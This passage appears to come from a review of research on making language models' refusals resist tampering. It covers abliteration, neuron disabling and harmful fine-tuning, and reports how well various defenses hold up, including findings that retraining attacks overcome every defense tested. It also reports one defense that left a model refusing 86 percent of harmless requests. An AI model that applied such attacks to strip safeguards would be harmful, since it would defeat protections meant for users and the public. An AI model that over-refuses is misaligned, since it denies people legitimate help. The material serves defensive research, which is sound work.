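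Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, tested a similar idea against attacks that disable neurons. During safety training, they switched off the 8,000 neurons that contributed most to refusals, along with a random 15 percent of the others at each step. They used this form of dropout to create backups on purpose. All the neurons are active in the finished model. The table gives the percentage of 313 harmful requests that succeeded under the strongest of the main attacks.

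| Model | No added defense | Ordinary safety training | Training with neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79 | 56 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 | 65 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | 78 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86 | 81 | 6 |
| Llama 1B | 67 | 42 | 12 |
| Llama 3B | 56 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 8B | 71 | 45 | 2 |

The middle column shows how much of the benefit comes from extra safety training alone. That training accounts for nearly all of the benefit in Llama 3B, but in the Qwen models, spreading the refusals made most of the difference. Scores on general tests did not fall. *NeuronGuard* (2026) extends the approach by identifying the important neurons again during training, so that the signal keeps spreading to new ones.

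Changing how a model refuses may have a similar effect. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained three small models to introduce the topic neutrally, refuse, and then give an ethical reason. Abliteration, an attack that removes a model's refusal direction, cut Llama 2 7B's refusal rate from 100 to 21 percent without this training, but only to 93 percent with it. The attacked model's general knowledge score also fell from 46.4 to 41.8, and 11 percent of its answers were no longer coherent.

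Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the protection to a more widely spread refusal signal, but their measurements allow another explanation. Even before any attack, the new training had also reduced the distance between Llama's average activations for harmful and harmless requests from 112 to 75, so an attacker who looks for that difference has less to find.

In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a model so that its representations of harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction an attacker would look for, while it continues to refuse the harmful ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most effective of five attacks produced a harm score of 0.85 without the defense and 0.17 with it.

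Their comparison of seven defenses on eight models also shows how misleading a low harm score can be. One defense reduced harm almost to zero in a small Llama model, which then refused 86 percent of harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues therefore use a combined score:

score = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and willingness to answer harmless requests) × (share of general knowledge kept)

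A model that answers only 17 percent of questions directly can't score above 0.17, however harmless it is. Averaged over the eight models, INSEP scored 0.80, the next best defense 0.56 and the undefended models 0.47. Two of the seven defenses scored below the undefended models on average. One was Truong's (2026) method of disguising the refusal signal, introduced in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*. Truong had reported that, after an attack, the method raised refusals by 2 percentage points in one model and 15 in another.

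Brugere and colleagues designed the method that ranked first in their own comparison. Their tests did not include attackers who search for a new direction in the defended model or who retrain it.

### Defenses against retraining

Retraining is a harder test than disabling a chosen part of the model, because an attacker can change any of the weights. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, including five with published defenses. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's general knowledge score by no more than 10 percent. For every model, at least one of these attacks raised the harm score above 0.74. Larger size did not protect models in preliminary tests, where the same attack raised the harm score to 0.93 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

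The researchers also applied seven defenses themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. One of the two carefully tuned defenses cut the harm score in Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weakened attack, but scores for both stayed at 0.82 or higher under the full-strength version.

Defenses can therefore make an attack harder without preventing it, and it is easy to overestimate how much harder. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that designers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best defenses tested by outsiders have withstood only several hundred.

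If later training tends to move a model back toward its pretrained behavior, a developer could change what the model learns in pretraining. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) compared models whose pretraining data had received different safety treatments. Refusal examples alone were easy to neutralize. A combination of refusals, filtered data, rewritten text and safety labels was harder to neutralize, but the attacks edited activations and did not retrain the models.

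*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose pretraining data was filtered to remove knowledge that could help someone misuse biology. These models appeared to resist more hostile fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. The safeguard does not depend on refusals, so an attacker who removes them still has to teach the model the missing material. But filtering helps only when the danger lies in specialized knowledge that a developer can leave out. It would not stop a model from writing a bullying message, which requires only ordinary language.
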